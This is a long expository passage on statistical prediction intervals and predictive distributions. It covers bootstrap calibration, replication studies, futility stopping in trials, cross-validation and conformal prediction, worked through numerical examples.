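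Cox suggested in 1975 that statisticians calculate the approximate shortfall in coverage and raise the nominal level to compensate. With four light bulbs and a known standard deviation of 100 hours, the upper 95% plug-in limit is 164 hours above the sample mean. The approximate shortfall is 0.085/n, or 2.1 percentage points for n = 4, so the engineer uses the 97.1% limit of the plug-in distribution, which is 190 hours above the mean. This is slightly higher than the exact limit of 184 hours, but it raises the coverage from 92.9% to 95.5%.

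In most models the shortfall depends on the unknown parameters, so the statistician has to estimate it, often without a convenient formula. In 1990 Rudolf Beran used simulation instead, through the bootstrap, which treats a fitted model as if it were true and generates artificial data from it.

She simulates ten cubes from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, her own estimates. She makes a plug-in forecast from the mean and standard deviation of these ten artificial cubes. She then simulates an eleventh cube, again from the distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and records its percentile in that forecast. After thousands of repetitions, she finds that 95% of the percentiles are below about 97.3. She therefore uses the 97.3rd percentile of her real plug-in distribution, which is 59.6.

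This agrees with the limit from the t distribution, apart from simulation error. Tian and colleagues prove in their review that Beran's method is exact for the normal and every other location-scale family when all observations are complete. Beran showed that in other regular problems the coverage error is of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for the plug-in limit. Doubling the sample therefore cuts the calibrated error to about a quarter and the plug-in error to about half.

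Not every improvement on the plug-in method achieves this. Hall, Peng and Tajvidi found in *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood or bootstrap methods* that intervals from predictive likelihood still have coverage error of order 1/n.

Beran's proof doesn't apply to warranty returns, because it assumes that the plug-in distribution approaches the true one as the data grow. Tian and colleagues prove that a version of his calibration still reaches the right coverage in the limit.

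### Predictive distributions without a prior

As with the concrete, a frequentist can combine the limits at all levels into a distribution whose 95th percentile is the 95% limit. Lawless and Fredette (2005), in *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, define frequentist predictive distributions this way, as confidence distributions. For the pump whose records ended at the sixth breakdown, the pivot gives a probability of (3/(3 + t))⁶ that the wait exceeds t years. The probability of waiting more than a year is (3/4)⁶, or 17.8%, the same as the Bayesian answer with the 1/θ prior.

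Another construction uses the Bayesian integral but replaces the posterior with a distribution for the parameter that needs no prior. This can be a fiducial distribution, or a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence limits for the parameter at every level. The bootstrap can also produce such a distribution. The statistician simulates many data sets from the fitted model, estimates the parameters from each, and averages the resulting forecasts. Tian and colleagues call this the direct bootstrap.

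A variant, the GPQ bootstrap (for "generalized pivotal quantity"), reverses the errors found in the simulation. Suppose the builder's ten artificial cubes have mean 48 and standard deviation 4. The direct bootstrap includes a forecast with those values, but the GPQ bootstrap corrects them first. The artificial mean is below the simulation's true mean, 50, by half an artificial standard deviation. If her real sample is off in the same way, the real mean is half of 5 above 50, or 52.5. Likewise, the artificial standard deviation is 4/5 of the simulation's true value, 5, so the real one would be 5 × 5/4, or 6.25. Averaging the forecasts from many such corrected pairs reproduces the t distribution.

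The paper on future failures compares these methods on Product A and on two data sets with fewer failures. In the first, 6 bearing cages in aircraft engines had failed and 1,697 were still in service. In the second, 8 of 20,000 tubes in nuclear steam generators had cracked within three years.

| Lower and upper 95% bounds | Plug-in | Calibration | Direct bootstrap | GPQ bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
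| Product A, next 12 months | 23 to 42 | 20 to 46 | 20 to 47 | 20 to 47 |
| Bearing cages, next 300 hours | 2 to 9 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 20 |
| Steam generator tubes, next 7 years | 138 to 180 | not computable | 28 to 4,343 | 23 to 1,890 |

For the tubes, the plug-in method gives a precise forecast from eight cracks, while the bootstrap methods give upper bounds so high that they rule out almost nothing. The authors say such bounds may be useful only as a warning that the uncertainty is huge.

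The main simulations used 5,000 data sets for each of many combinations of conditions, with 5 to 45 failures expected before the forecast. The plug-in method's coverage did not approach the nominal level as the number of failures grew, and it was further off when a smaller share of the units had failed. The direct and GPQ bootstraps came close to the nominal level. Calibration did less well, partly because it also simulates the number of survivors, which the manufacturer already knows. The paper recommends the direct bootstrap for general use, although the GPQ bootstrap had better coverage in a further simulation with very few failures.

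The ranking of methods is different for forecasts of a single new observation. In the review's simulations with gamma-distributed data, calibration did best and the direct bootstrap did no better than the plug-in method.

None of these methods protects against choosing the wrong lifetime distribution. Different distributions can agree closely over the first few years but diverge later, in the period being forecast. If lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution and the manufacturer fits a lognormal one, all the methods will predict too few failures. When the manufacturer can't choose a distribution from the data alone, Tian and colleagues suggest relying on knowledge of how the product fails, or comparing the forecasts from several distributions.

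### Do frequentists now have probabilities?

These distributions partly answer Geisser's complaint that frequentist prediction attaches no probability to the next observation. The manager can say there is a 17.8% chance of more than a year without a breakdown. If she makes such forecasts for many pumps, 95% of the waits will fall below the 95th percentiles of her distributions, whatever the pumps' breakdown rates.

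But the guarantee applies only to her percentiles, not to her probabilities for a fixed event. Suppose she collects all the cases in which she gave a 17.8% chance of a year without a breakdown. Such a year follows in 13.5% of those cases if every pump breaks down twice a year on average, and in 36.8% if every pump breaks down once a year on average. The 17.8% would be right only for a suitable mixture of pumps, which a Bayesian would describe with a prior.

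Frequentists can narrow the gap by conditioning on features of the sample that indicate how informative it is. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox consider observations drawn uniformly from an interval of length one whose position is unknown. If the smallest observation is 3.01 and the largest is 3.99, the interval must start between 2.99 and 3.01. If they are 3.40 and 3.50, it could start anywhere between 2.50 and 3.40. The range of the sample alone gives no information about where the interval lies, but it shows how precisely the sample locates it, so Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox would calculate coverage only among samples with the same range. This makes the 95% more relevant to the case at hand, but it still isn't a probability given all the data.

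### When Bayesian intervals miss

A Bayesian prediction interval has exactly its stated coverage on average over the prior. If the breakdown rates of a factory's pumps vary according to the manager's prior, her 95% limits will include 95% of the next breakdowns. The coverage at any one rate can be higher or lower than 95%. It is exact at every parameter value only in special cases, such as location-scale families with the 1/σ prior.

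Suppose experience with other pumps leads the manager to a gamma prior centred on two breakdowns a year, equivalent to having seen eight breakdowns in four years. After six breakdowns in three years, her limit for the next is 7(20^(1/14) − 1), or 1.67 years. Her rule has 96.2% coverage if the true rate is two a year, but only 73% if it is 0.5. Under her prior, a rate that low had only about one chance in a thousand, so she could argue that she had good reason not to plan for it. The limit would not suit a client who doesn't share her experience, or a regulator who wants a guarantee at every rate.

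A frequentist could also reach 1.67 years by treating the earlier breakdowns as real data and adding them to the record. This is not possible if the manager has an expert's opinion instead of earlier breakdowns. Hinkley points out that the pivotal approach requires prior information to be expressed as another pivot, which is difficult to do with an opinion.

### Counts, pairs and costs

Discrete outcomes remain awkward for frequentists even when the parameter cancels. Suppose the manager wants an upper bound on the number of breakdowns next year. Given the total over all four years, the number in the first three is binomial with probability 3/4, whatever the breakdown rate. The test based on this gives a 95% upper bound of six. Its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%, but is usually higher because the bound has to be a whole number. Jeffreys' prior gives a bound of five, without that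 guarantee.

The difficulty is greatest for an event that either happens or does not, such as a breakdown next year. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox suggest giving confidence limits for its probability or, where the same forecast recurs often, a single estimate that is right on average. For the probability of no breakdown next year, that estimate is (1 − 1/3)⁶, or 8.8%, compared with 13.5% for the plug-in method and 17.8% for the Bayesian one. The formula is meant for records much longer than the period forecast. For the next three years it gives (1 − 1)⁶, or zero, implying that a breakdown is certain.

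Predicting several values at once again raises the question of which region to choose. For the next two measurements from a normal distribution, Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox suggest a disc centred on the estimated mean, since points outside it are less probable than points inside. For two exponential waiting times, the same reasoning gives a triangle. They also mention predicting the average and the difference of the two values, or the larger and the smaller, if those matter more. Confidence distributions don't settle this choice, because statisticians have not agreed on how to define one for several parameters together.

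The lack of a probability matters most when a decision depends on costs, as with the builder's insurance. Suppose a breakdown next year would cost the plant £1,000, and the manager can avoid the loss by renting a backup pump for £850. Renting is cheaper on average if the probability of a breakdown is above 85%. The plug-in probability is 86.5%, so she would rent. The Bayesian probability with the 1/θ prior is 82.2%, so she would not. A frequentist can compare the two rules by their average cost over repeated three-year records. The plug-in rule rents after six or more breakdowns and the Bayesian rule after seven or more, so they differ only when there are exactly six. The plug-in rule is cheaper on average if the true rate is above about 1.9 a year, and the Bayesian rule is cheaper below that. To choose between them, the manager has to decide how much weight to give to the rates on either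 side of 1.9.

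## Predicting a study's result: a repeated mouse experiment and a half-finished trial

The plant manager wanted to forecast the next event in a series, but researchers often want to predict the result of a whole study. A laboratory may want to know what it would find if it repeated an experiment, and doctors halfway through a trial may want to know how it will end. Both results are observables, and the formulas for concrete cubes and seeds can predict them with small changes.

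### Ten mice in each group

Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to ten mice, leaves ten others untreated, and measures the level of a protein in all twenty. The untreated mice average 12.80 units and the treated mice 17.03, with a standard deviation of 4.5 within the groups. The difference of 4.23 units is an effect size of 0.94 standard deviations. The usual test gives a p-value of 0.05, which means that if the drug did nothing, 5% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large in either direction. By convention the result is just statistically significant.

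The laboratory has already tested N = 10 mice per group. It now plans another experiment with M mice per group and wants to predict D, the difference between the two group averages in the new experiment. The model is the same as in the concrete example, except that each group has its own mean. The prior is again flat in the means and in the logarithm of σ.

If the laboratory knew σ, the posterior distribution of the long-run difference between the groups would be normal with mean 4.23 and variance 2σ²/N, because each group's average contributes σ²/N. The next experiment's result would scatter around the long-run difference with variance 2σ²/M. Averaging over the long-run difference adds the two variances, so D is normal with mean 4.23 and variance 2σ²(1/N + 1/M). With the estimate s = 4.5 in place of σ, this becomes a t distribution, as it did for the concrete, here with 18 degrees of freedom:

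t = (D − 4.23) / (4.5 √(2/N + 2/M))

For an exact repeat, M is 10 and the denominator is 2.85. A difference of zero is 1.49 units of t below the centre, so the probability that the treated mice come out lower is 0.08. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Mice per group in the next experiment | 95% prediction interval for the difference | Treated group lower | Treated group at least 50% higher |
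|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.8 to 18.3 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 10 | −1.7 to 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 100 | −0.2 to 8.7 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.0 to 8.5 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

As M grows, the prediction interval shrinks to the confidence interval for the parameter in the last row, just as it did for the average of more and more cubes. M can range from one, for the next observation, to infinity, for the parameter, and the laboratory can set it to the size of the study it intends to run. A company that has finished a small trial, for example, can set M to the number of patients in the large trial it would have to pay for next.

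The 0.27 is the chance that one treated mouse has a lower level than one untreated mouse. It compares two different animals, so it is not the chance that the drug would lower the level in a particular mouse.

The last column is about whether the drug has a large effect, which many laboratories care about more. The first experiment showed a gain of about a third. To find the chance of a gain of more than 50%, the laboratory predicts the treated average minus 1.5 times the untreated average. This difference is centred on 17.03 − 19.20 = −2.17, and the probability that it exceeds zero in an exact repeat is 0.28.

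In this column the probability rises as the next experiment gets smaller. The best estimate is below a 50% gain, so the extra scatter of a small experiment makes a result above 50% more likely. A laboratory would have a better chance of showing a 50% gain with two mice than with two hundred. A predictive probability therefore cannot measure the strength of the evidence by itself. A reader also needs to know M and which event is being predicted.

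### Significant again

An exact repeat of the experiment would have about an even chance of being statistically significant. It would need a difference of roughly 4.23, since that was only just enough the first time. The predictive distribution is symmetric around 4.23, so about half of all repeats would fall short. The plug-in distribution has the same centre and gives the same answer.

The two methods give different answers when the first result is stronger or the repeat is larger. Treating σ as known in the next table changes the figures only a little.

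| First p-value | Repeat of the same size: predictive | Plug-in | Repeat four times as large: predictive | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 81% | 97.5% |
| 0.005 | 73% | 80% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The plug-in columns matter in practice because researchers often plan a repeat by assuming that the published effect is the true one and calculating their chance of detecting it, which they call statistical power. This is a plug-in prediction. If the first p-value is 0.05 and the repeat uses four times as many mice, the researchers would expect to fail one time in 40, but they should expect to fail nearly one time in five.

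The repeat's p-value is even harder to predict than whether the repeat will be significant. After a first p-value of 0.05, the middle 80% of repeats of the same size would have p-values from about 0.0002 to 0.88. *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* notes that researchers commonly suppose an independent repeat is likely to produce a similarly small p-value. Specialists can be optimistic too. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* collected forecasts for six studies, and 73% of the forecasts put the chance of a significant repeat above 50%, while 49% put it above 75%. The same experts were more doubtful that the repeats would match the original effect sizes, with median forecasts of 50% for four studies and 40% and 25% for the other two.

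### Readers who set the dial wrongly

A person renting a boulder for one slide needs the first row of the mouse table, M = 1, but a chart with confidence intervals gives the last row. In the first experiment by Hofman and colleagues, showing prediction intervals instead reduced participants' overestimate of the special boulder's value but did not remove it. The boulder gave a 57% chance of winning. Participants who saw confidence intervals put that chance at 86% on average, and those who saw prediction intervals put it at 67%. With 250 Ice Dollars at stake, the confidence-interval group was willing to pay 80 for the boulder and the prediction-interval group 50. The rental is worth 17.50 to someone who cares only about average winnings, because it raises the chance of winning by seven percentage points.

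Some participants saw one interval in the chart and read about both in the caption. This narrowed the gap in average payments to 72 against 54, so the caption only partly made up for leaving the other interval out of the chart. These averages exclude about a quarter of the participants, who gave a figure other than 50% for the chance of winning with two standard boulders. Including them made little difference.

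A second experiment, with another 2,400 recruits, added a much better boulder, which slid 116 metres on average and would win 76% of the time. It also added two charts, one with confidence intervals on the wider axis that prediction intervals need, and an animation that repeatedly showed one random slide of each boulder. For the weaker boulder, participants would pay 88 Ice Dollars after seeing ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the wider axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. The true chance of winning was 19 points higher with the stronger special boulder than with the weaker one, but the chance participants stated rose by only 3 points among those who saw confidence intervals and by 10 among those who saw prediction intervals or the animation.

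The participants then placed 100 virtual balls in 20 bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. Whichever chart they had seen, they got the average distances about right. For the weaker boulder, the true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. Participants who had seen confidence intervals spread the balls with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, while those who had seen prediction intervals or the animation overshot slightly, at about 17.5. The confidence interval group therefore understood the means but mistook the narrow interval for the spread of single slides.

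Showing both kinds of uncertainty in one chart seems to have little downside. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it improved experts' judgements of the effect and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the results.

Published charts make the confusion easy. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and 5% were unexplained. They also speculated that narrow bars could reinforce stereotypes by suggesting that everyone in one group outdoes everyone in another. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) followed this up with charts of social outcomes. Readers agreed more strongly with statements that attributed a gap between groups to the people in them when the chart showed only averages than when it showed prediction intervals.

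But more information does not always help. In *Not a panacea*, medical students read research abstracts with varying amounts of detail, and most inferred clinical relevance directly from statistical significance. In one medical context, the share who did so fell from 88% to 61% when the abstract contained more information, but two other contexts showed no consistent pattern.

All the boulder questions were about single slides, which favoured the prediction interval. Hofman and colleagues did not ask participants how certain it was that the special boulder is better on average, and they leave that question for later work. Participants who saw the wide, heavily overlapping prediction intervals might have doubted it, although 1,000 slides of each boulder left little room for doubt.

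### Replications and their prediction intervals

The formula with 1/N + 1/M also helps judge whether a replication agrees with the original. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, worked out the method for means, correlations and standardised differences. If the replication's result falls inside the 95% prediction interval calculated from the original, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

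In 2015 the journal *Science* published a large project that had repeated psychology studies from 2008. News reports focused on the finding that only 36% of the originals had "replicated", meaning that the repeat was also significant. Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, calculated prediction intervals instead and reported that 77% of the replication effects fell within them. They concluded that the project's results were statistically consistent with what one might expect from repeating the studies.

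That conclusion is too generous. If the originals had been unbiased and the repeats faithful, about 95% of the replication effects should have fallen inside the intervals, so misses were four to five times as frequent as expected. Leek (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, was more candid. He reported 72% inside the interval and 77% inside or above it, and acknowledged that 95% was expected. Only two replications came out above their intervals, whereas chance would have put roughly as many above as below.

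The 77% also includes many originals that were too imprecise to contradict. Suppose a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03, and a repeat with 100 people finds a correlation of zero. The repeat counts as a success because zero is inside its 95% prediction interval, which runs from −0.04 to 0.58. Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, note the irony that a more uncertain original is harder to refute. By the same criterion, their own replications of positive effects succeeded in 56 of 97 cases (58%).

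*Realistic Expectations for Replications* warns against being reassured by wide prediction intervals. It replies to Spence and Stanley, who had argued that a single failed replication might matter less than people assume. Using the prediction intervals that Spence and Stanley later promoted, it shows that their earlier claims were far too pessimistic. A failure in a well-designed study with enough participants should count against the original, because otherwise nobody could produce evidence against a published result.

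In the largest recent test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Typical power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, so the plug-in forecast was that a typical replication would almost certainly succeed. Only 55% of the claims again gave a significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications.

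These data also test the centre of the predictive distribution. If a forecast is centred on the original result, about half the replications should be weaker than the original. Among the papers whose effects could be converted to correlations, 80% had a weaker replication.

Tyner and colleagues judged success by 13 measures, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. The prediction interval gave about half. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) then calculated how such measures behave at this project's sample sizes, assuming the original result is always significant. The prediction interval reliably distinguished equal effects from unequal ones only when both studies had more than 2,000 participants, and the median original had 218. With less data, it often missed real differences. When there was no true effect, it often found a false difference,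 because the original had to overestimate the effect to become significant. They add that when the model's assumptions hold, no other unbiased test of the same hypothesis is more powerful. One original and one replication therefore often contain too little information to settle the question, whatever the formula.

Leek reaches the related conclusion that a complete replication is only a single observation, because he defines a successful replication as new data from the same distribution as the old. An assessor checking a distribution from one draw is in the same position as Geisser's client with one light bulb.

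### The filter before publication

Selective publication, which can explain the shrinking effects, is the most serious limit on predictive inference from published studies. Suppose a drug truly raises the protein level by half a standard deviation, and many laboratories test it on ten mice per group. About one experiment in five will find a significant increase. If journals publish only those, the average published effect will be about 1.13 standard deviations, more than twice the true effect. From a result of that size, the predictive formula gives a 65% chance that an exact repeat will be significant, although the real chance is still about 20%.

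The laboratory did the integral correctly, but its model treats the published result as a random draw when it is one of the lucky fifth. Predictive inference offers no special protection against this. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* explains that researchers can try many analyses and report the one with the "nicest" result, whether that is a small p-value or a set of accurate-looking predictions, and that either way the reported result will overstate the real one.

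To correct for the filter, a statistician must include it in the model. Van Aert and colleagues compare methods that combine an original study with its replication but treat the original as a result that had to be significant. When there is no true effect, ordinary pooling overestimates the correlation by as much as 0.08, while the best of the corrected methods is off by 0.011 at most. For the 2026 replications, the corrected estimates were much closer to the replication results than to the original ones. These methods estimate a parameter, the effect that the two studies share, though a predictivist could use that estimate to forecast a third study.

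Geisser's sly client suggests another remedy. If a laboratory publishes its forecast of a repeat, with M stated, anyone who runs the repeat can test that forecast. The forecasts in the example would visibly fail much more often than they should, which would reveal the bias afterward but not remove it from any single forecast.

### Halfway through a trial

The filter matters less when researchers forecast the rest of their own trial, because nobody selected the first half for its result. Suppose a trial of a cancer drug will enrol 40 patients, and under its plan the drug counts as promising if at least 25 respond. Of the first 20 patients, 10 have responded, so at least 15 of the remaining 20 must respond.

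If the doctors take the response rate to be exactly 0.5, the probability of 15 or more responses in 20 is 0.021. But ten responses out of twenty is weak evidence that the rate is 0.5. The probability would be 0.126 at a rate of 0.6 and 0.416 at 0.7. Averaging this probability over the posterior under a uniform prior, with the beta-binomial formula from the gardener's seed example, gives 0.069, more than three times the plug-in figure of 0.021.

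| Responses among the first 20 | Responses still needed from 20 | Predictive probability of success | Plug-in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 14 | 11 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The plug-in method gives too low a chance of success in the upper rows and too high a chance in the last one. With 12 responses the two methods agree, because uncertainty about the response rate raises and lowers the chance of success by about the same amount.

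The posterior probability that the drug's long-run response rate is above 25/40 is 0.12, almost twice the predictive probability that the trial will reach its target. A drug that good could still miss the target because too few patients responded in the first half. The predictive probability is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether to finish the trial.

A trial plan can use this probability to stop early when success has become unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility. Suppose the doctors will stop if the predictive probability at the halfway point is below 0.10. They would then stop if 10 or fewer patients had responded, since with 11 responses the probability is 0.20. If the true response rate is 0.5, the rule stops 59% of trials, and each stopped trial enrolls 20 fewer patients. If the true rate is 0.7, it stops about 5% of them, and the chance that the trial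 succeeds falls only from 88.5% to 86.9%. A frequentist can judge the rule by these percentages alone and use it without believing the prior.

The prior can change the decision, however. If an earlier trial of the same drug in similar patients had produced 14 responses out of 20, the doctors might add those patients to the record. The predictive probability would then be 0.17, and the trial would continue. A sceptic could reply that the earlier patients were healthier, or that the company ran several early trials and mentioned only this one, in which case selective reporting could bias the prior.

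Geisser published on this use of prediction himself, with a 1992 paper on when to cut sampling short and a 1994 paper with Wesley Johnson on interim analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration has also accepted the idea. Its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices allows a company to write a predictive probability into the trial plan as its stopping rule. The trial may end early with a claim of success if the probability is high enough, or for futility if it is low. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, whose plans allow changes as data come in, the agency applies broadly the same principles to Bayesian designs as to others and expects companies to simulate how often a complicated design would give a wrong result.

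A rule that stops a trial early for success needs a closer check than one that stops it for futility. Stopping for futility can only reduce the number of useless drugs that pass. In this trial, a drug with a true response rate of 0.5 has a 7.7% chance of succeeding without futility stopping and a 7.2% chance with it. Declaring success early, based on predicted results for patients not yet treated, can raise that chance, and the predictive probability alone does not show by how much.

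### A treatment for a million people

The mouse example can make a good treatment look doubtful. A health ministry sets policy for millions of people, so it cares about the mean, not whether one treated patient will do better than one untreated patient. Hofman and colleagues chose their questions to fit people deciding for themselves, and they note that policymakers may care more about the average over a large group.

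Suppose that in a trial with 10,000 patients per group, 5% of the untreated patients die and 4% of the treated ones. If we pick one patient from each group at random, the two have the same outcome in 91.4% of pairs, only the untreated patient dies in 4.8%, and only the treated one dies in 3.8%. A health ministry that compares a million treated patients with a million untreated ones should expect about 10,000 fewer deaths among the treated, though someone who saw only the figures for pairs might think the drug hardly worth using.

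A predictivist reaches the second figure by setting M to a million. The 95% prediction interval for the number of deaths avoided is then 10,000 ± 5,800, and the confidence interval for the parameter, multiplied by a million, is 10,000 ± 5,700. The two intervals are nearly the same, as with the wholesaler's light bulbs. The objection therefore defeats the advice to always predict single cases, but not predictivism, which allows any M.

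For a rare disease the two answers differ again, because M can no longer be treated as infinite. Suppose a trial had 100 patients per group and the ministry expects only about 200 more patients. For a comparison of 100 future treated patients with 100 untreated ones, 1/M is as large as 1/N, and the prediction interval is 1.41 times as wide as the confidence interval.

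## Predicting one patient without a parametric model

The health ministry needed an average over many patients, but a doctor has to predict the outcome for one patient. Most of the forecasts so far relied on a model such as the normal or the binomial. A doctor who trusts no such model has no parameter to average over or cancel out, but she can still test a prediction method on patients whose outcomes she knows and measure its errors.

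### Leaving out one patient at a time

Suppose a doctor expects a new drug to lower blood pressure by 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit). In her first four patients it falls by 8, 14, 16 and 22, an average of 15. For the fifth patient she might mix the average with her guess:

prediction = a × (sample mean) + (1 − a) × (guess)

The doctor can choose the weight a with the method Geisser applied to the lifetimes, which he called predictive sample reuse. It needs no distribution for the falls. She leaves out one patient, predicts that patient's fall from her guess and the mean of the other three, and records the squared error. She does this for each patient in turn and picks the weight, here 0.6, that makes the average squared error smallest.

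| Fall of the patient left out | Mean of the other three | Prediction with a = 0.6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 15.3 | 13.2 | −0.8 |
| 16 | 14.7 | 12.8 | −3.2 |
| 22 | 12.7 | 11.6 | −10.4 |

The average squared error is 40, compared with 44.4 for the mean alone and 50 for the guess alone. The doctor therefore predicts 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 for the fifth patient.

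For N patients the best weight has a simple formula:

a = (t² − 1) / (t² + 1/(N − 1))

t is the distance between the sample mean and the guess, in standard errors. The standard error is 2.9, so t² is 3. When t² is 1 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, which is why Geisser's engineer kept her guess. For these patients, the formula would have kept any guess between about 12.1 and 17.9. The table shows why the mean gets no weight until it is some distance from the guess. Leaving out the patient with the largest fall lowers the mean of the others, and leaving out the one with the smallest fall raises it, so the mean always moves away from the value it has to predict.

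The British statistician Mervyn Stone found the method independently, and in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974) he derived the same weight for a guess of zero. He called a formula with an adjustable number a prescription, which a statistician writes for a client as a doctor does for a patient. A prescription succeeds or fails, but it is "neither true nor false". Statisticians had long set aside part of a sample to check a prediction made from the rest. Stone credited Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey with the first clear general account of leaving out one case at a time, which they said "squeezes the data almost dry".

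The figure of 40 understates the error, because the doctor used the same four patients to choose the weight and to test it. Stone's remedy is a second layer of cross-validation. The doctor leaves out one patient, chooses the weight again by leaving out each of the remaining three in turn, and then predicts the patient she left out first. Her average squared error is now 58.7, worse than for the mean alone or the guess alone, because four patients are too few to choose a weight well.

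With more data, cross-validation can reproduce results that statisticians had derived from models. Stone applied it to baseball players' batting averages after 45 times at bat, using a prescription that mixed each player's average with the average of all the players. Cross-validation gave the overall average a weight of 0.88. This is shrinkage of the kind James and Stein had derived for normal means, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

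Cross-validation gives the doctor a single number, 13, but she would also like a margin of error. Geisser knew of several attempts to extend the method to intervals, but in 1975 he wrote that it was not yet clear how satisfactory any of them were.

### Hill's equal gaps

In 1968 Bruce Hill, a Bayesian at the University of Michigan, proposed a predictive distribution that uses only the order of the past values. Nineteen past values divide the number line into 20 gaps, including those below the smallest value and above the largest. Hill assumed that the next value has a probability of 1/20 of falling in each gap. He called the assumption A(n), where n is the number of past values.

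The assumption doesn't specify where in a gap the next value will fall, so it often gives a range of probabilities. If 6 of 19 patients had a fall of more than 15, six gaps lie wholly above 15 and one contains it. The probability that the next patient's fall exceeds 15 is then between 6/20 and 7/20. *Nonparametric predictive inference*, the approach that Coolen and others built on A(n), reports these two bounds as lower and upper probabilities, as *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) explains. Hill and Mark Berliner used the assumption to predict how long new patients would survive on a treatment when some earlier patients were still alive.

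A(n) assumes more than exchangeability. If 20 patients are exchangeable and no two have the same fall, then before anyone sees the data, the twentieth is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Hill assigned the same probabilities after the first 19 falls are known. Suppose the first patient's pressure falls by 60. Under A(1), the next fall is as likely to be above 60 as below it, which no doctor would believe. Hill meant the assumption for people who know almost nothing about the scale of the values.

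Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, recounts that Fisher suggested a fiducial version of the assumption A(n) in 1939, and that Arthur Dempster, who stated it clearly in 1963, thought it had no Bayesian interpretation. Hill found one, but also proved that no prior with a total probability of one can satisfy A(n) exactly for exchangeable values without ties.

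The case of one past value shows why. Take any number c. Under A(1), the probability that the first value exceeds c and the second is larger still is half the probability that the first exceeds c. By exchangeability, the same holds with the two values swapped. These two cases cover every way both values can exceed c, so the probability that both do equals the probability that the first does. The second value is therefore certain to exceed c whenever the first does. Since this is true for every c, the two values must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that there are no ties.

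A(n) can therefore only be a limit of ordinary Bayesian forecasts. Hill reports that David Lane and William Sudderth proved it coherent in de Finetti's sense. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, stress that this coherence does not protect a forecaster against an opponent who may place infinitely many bets. A doctor will not meet such an opponent, and it matters much more whether she knows as little as A(n) implies.

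### From held-out errors to an interval

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and his collaborators developed from the 1990s, applies the weaker fact about ranks to a predictor's errors instead of to the outcomes. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. Suppose a clinic wants a 95% interval for the next patient's fall in blood pressure.

1. It uses some of its past patients to build a predictor from features such as age and starting pressure. The predictor can be a simple formula, a neural network or a physician's rule of thumb.
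2. It applies the predictor to 19 other past patients and records how far off each prediction was, ignoring the sign.
3. It ranks the 19 errors and finds the largest, say 9 mmHg.
4. It predicts the new patient's fall, say 12, and reports 12 ± 9, or 3 to 21.

The interval covers the next patient's outcome with a probability of at least 95% if the 20 patients, including the new one, are exchangeable. If the clinic knew the new patient's outcome, it could list all 20 errors. The predictor was built without data from any of these patients, so their errors are also exchangeable, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The interval misses only if the new patient's error is larger than all the others. At most one of the 20 errors can be, so the probability of a miss is at most 1/20.

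This argument assumes no particular distribution for the outcomes. It holds even if the predictor is bad, although the larger errors then make the interval wider. With n held-out patients, the clinic uses the error whose rank is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 patients, that is the 95th smallest error. With fewer than 19, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, so only an infinite interval guarantees 95% coverage.

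The clinic can also measure error in other ways. For example, it can divide each error by a rough estimate of how much similar patients vary, which gives predictable patients narrower intervals. The chosen measure is called the conformal score, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call choosing it the most important decision in using the method.

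Split conformal prediction uses part of the data to rank errors, which leaves less for building the predictor. The full version uses all the data for both. The clinic takes a possible outcome for the new patient, adds it to the data, rebuilds the predictor, and keeps the outcome if the new patient's error is not among the largest 5%. It repeats this for every possible outcome, which can take a lot of computing. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that this amounts to testing whether all the patients, old and new, are exchangeable, and keeping every outcome the test doesn't reject. Cox's construction gave the builder her interval for concrete in the same way, but with a test that assumed normally distributed strengths.

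Without assuming a normal distribution, the builder needs more data to predict with the same confidence. The range from the weakest to the strongest of her ten cubes contains the next cube's strength with probability 9/11, or 82%, whatever the distribution. A formula in *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (2025) implies that she would need 39 cubes for 95%, which the normal model gave her with ten.

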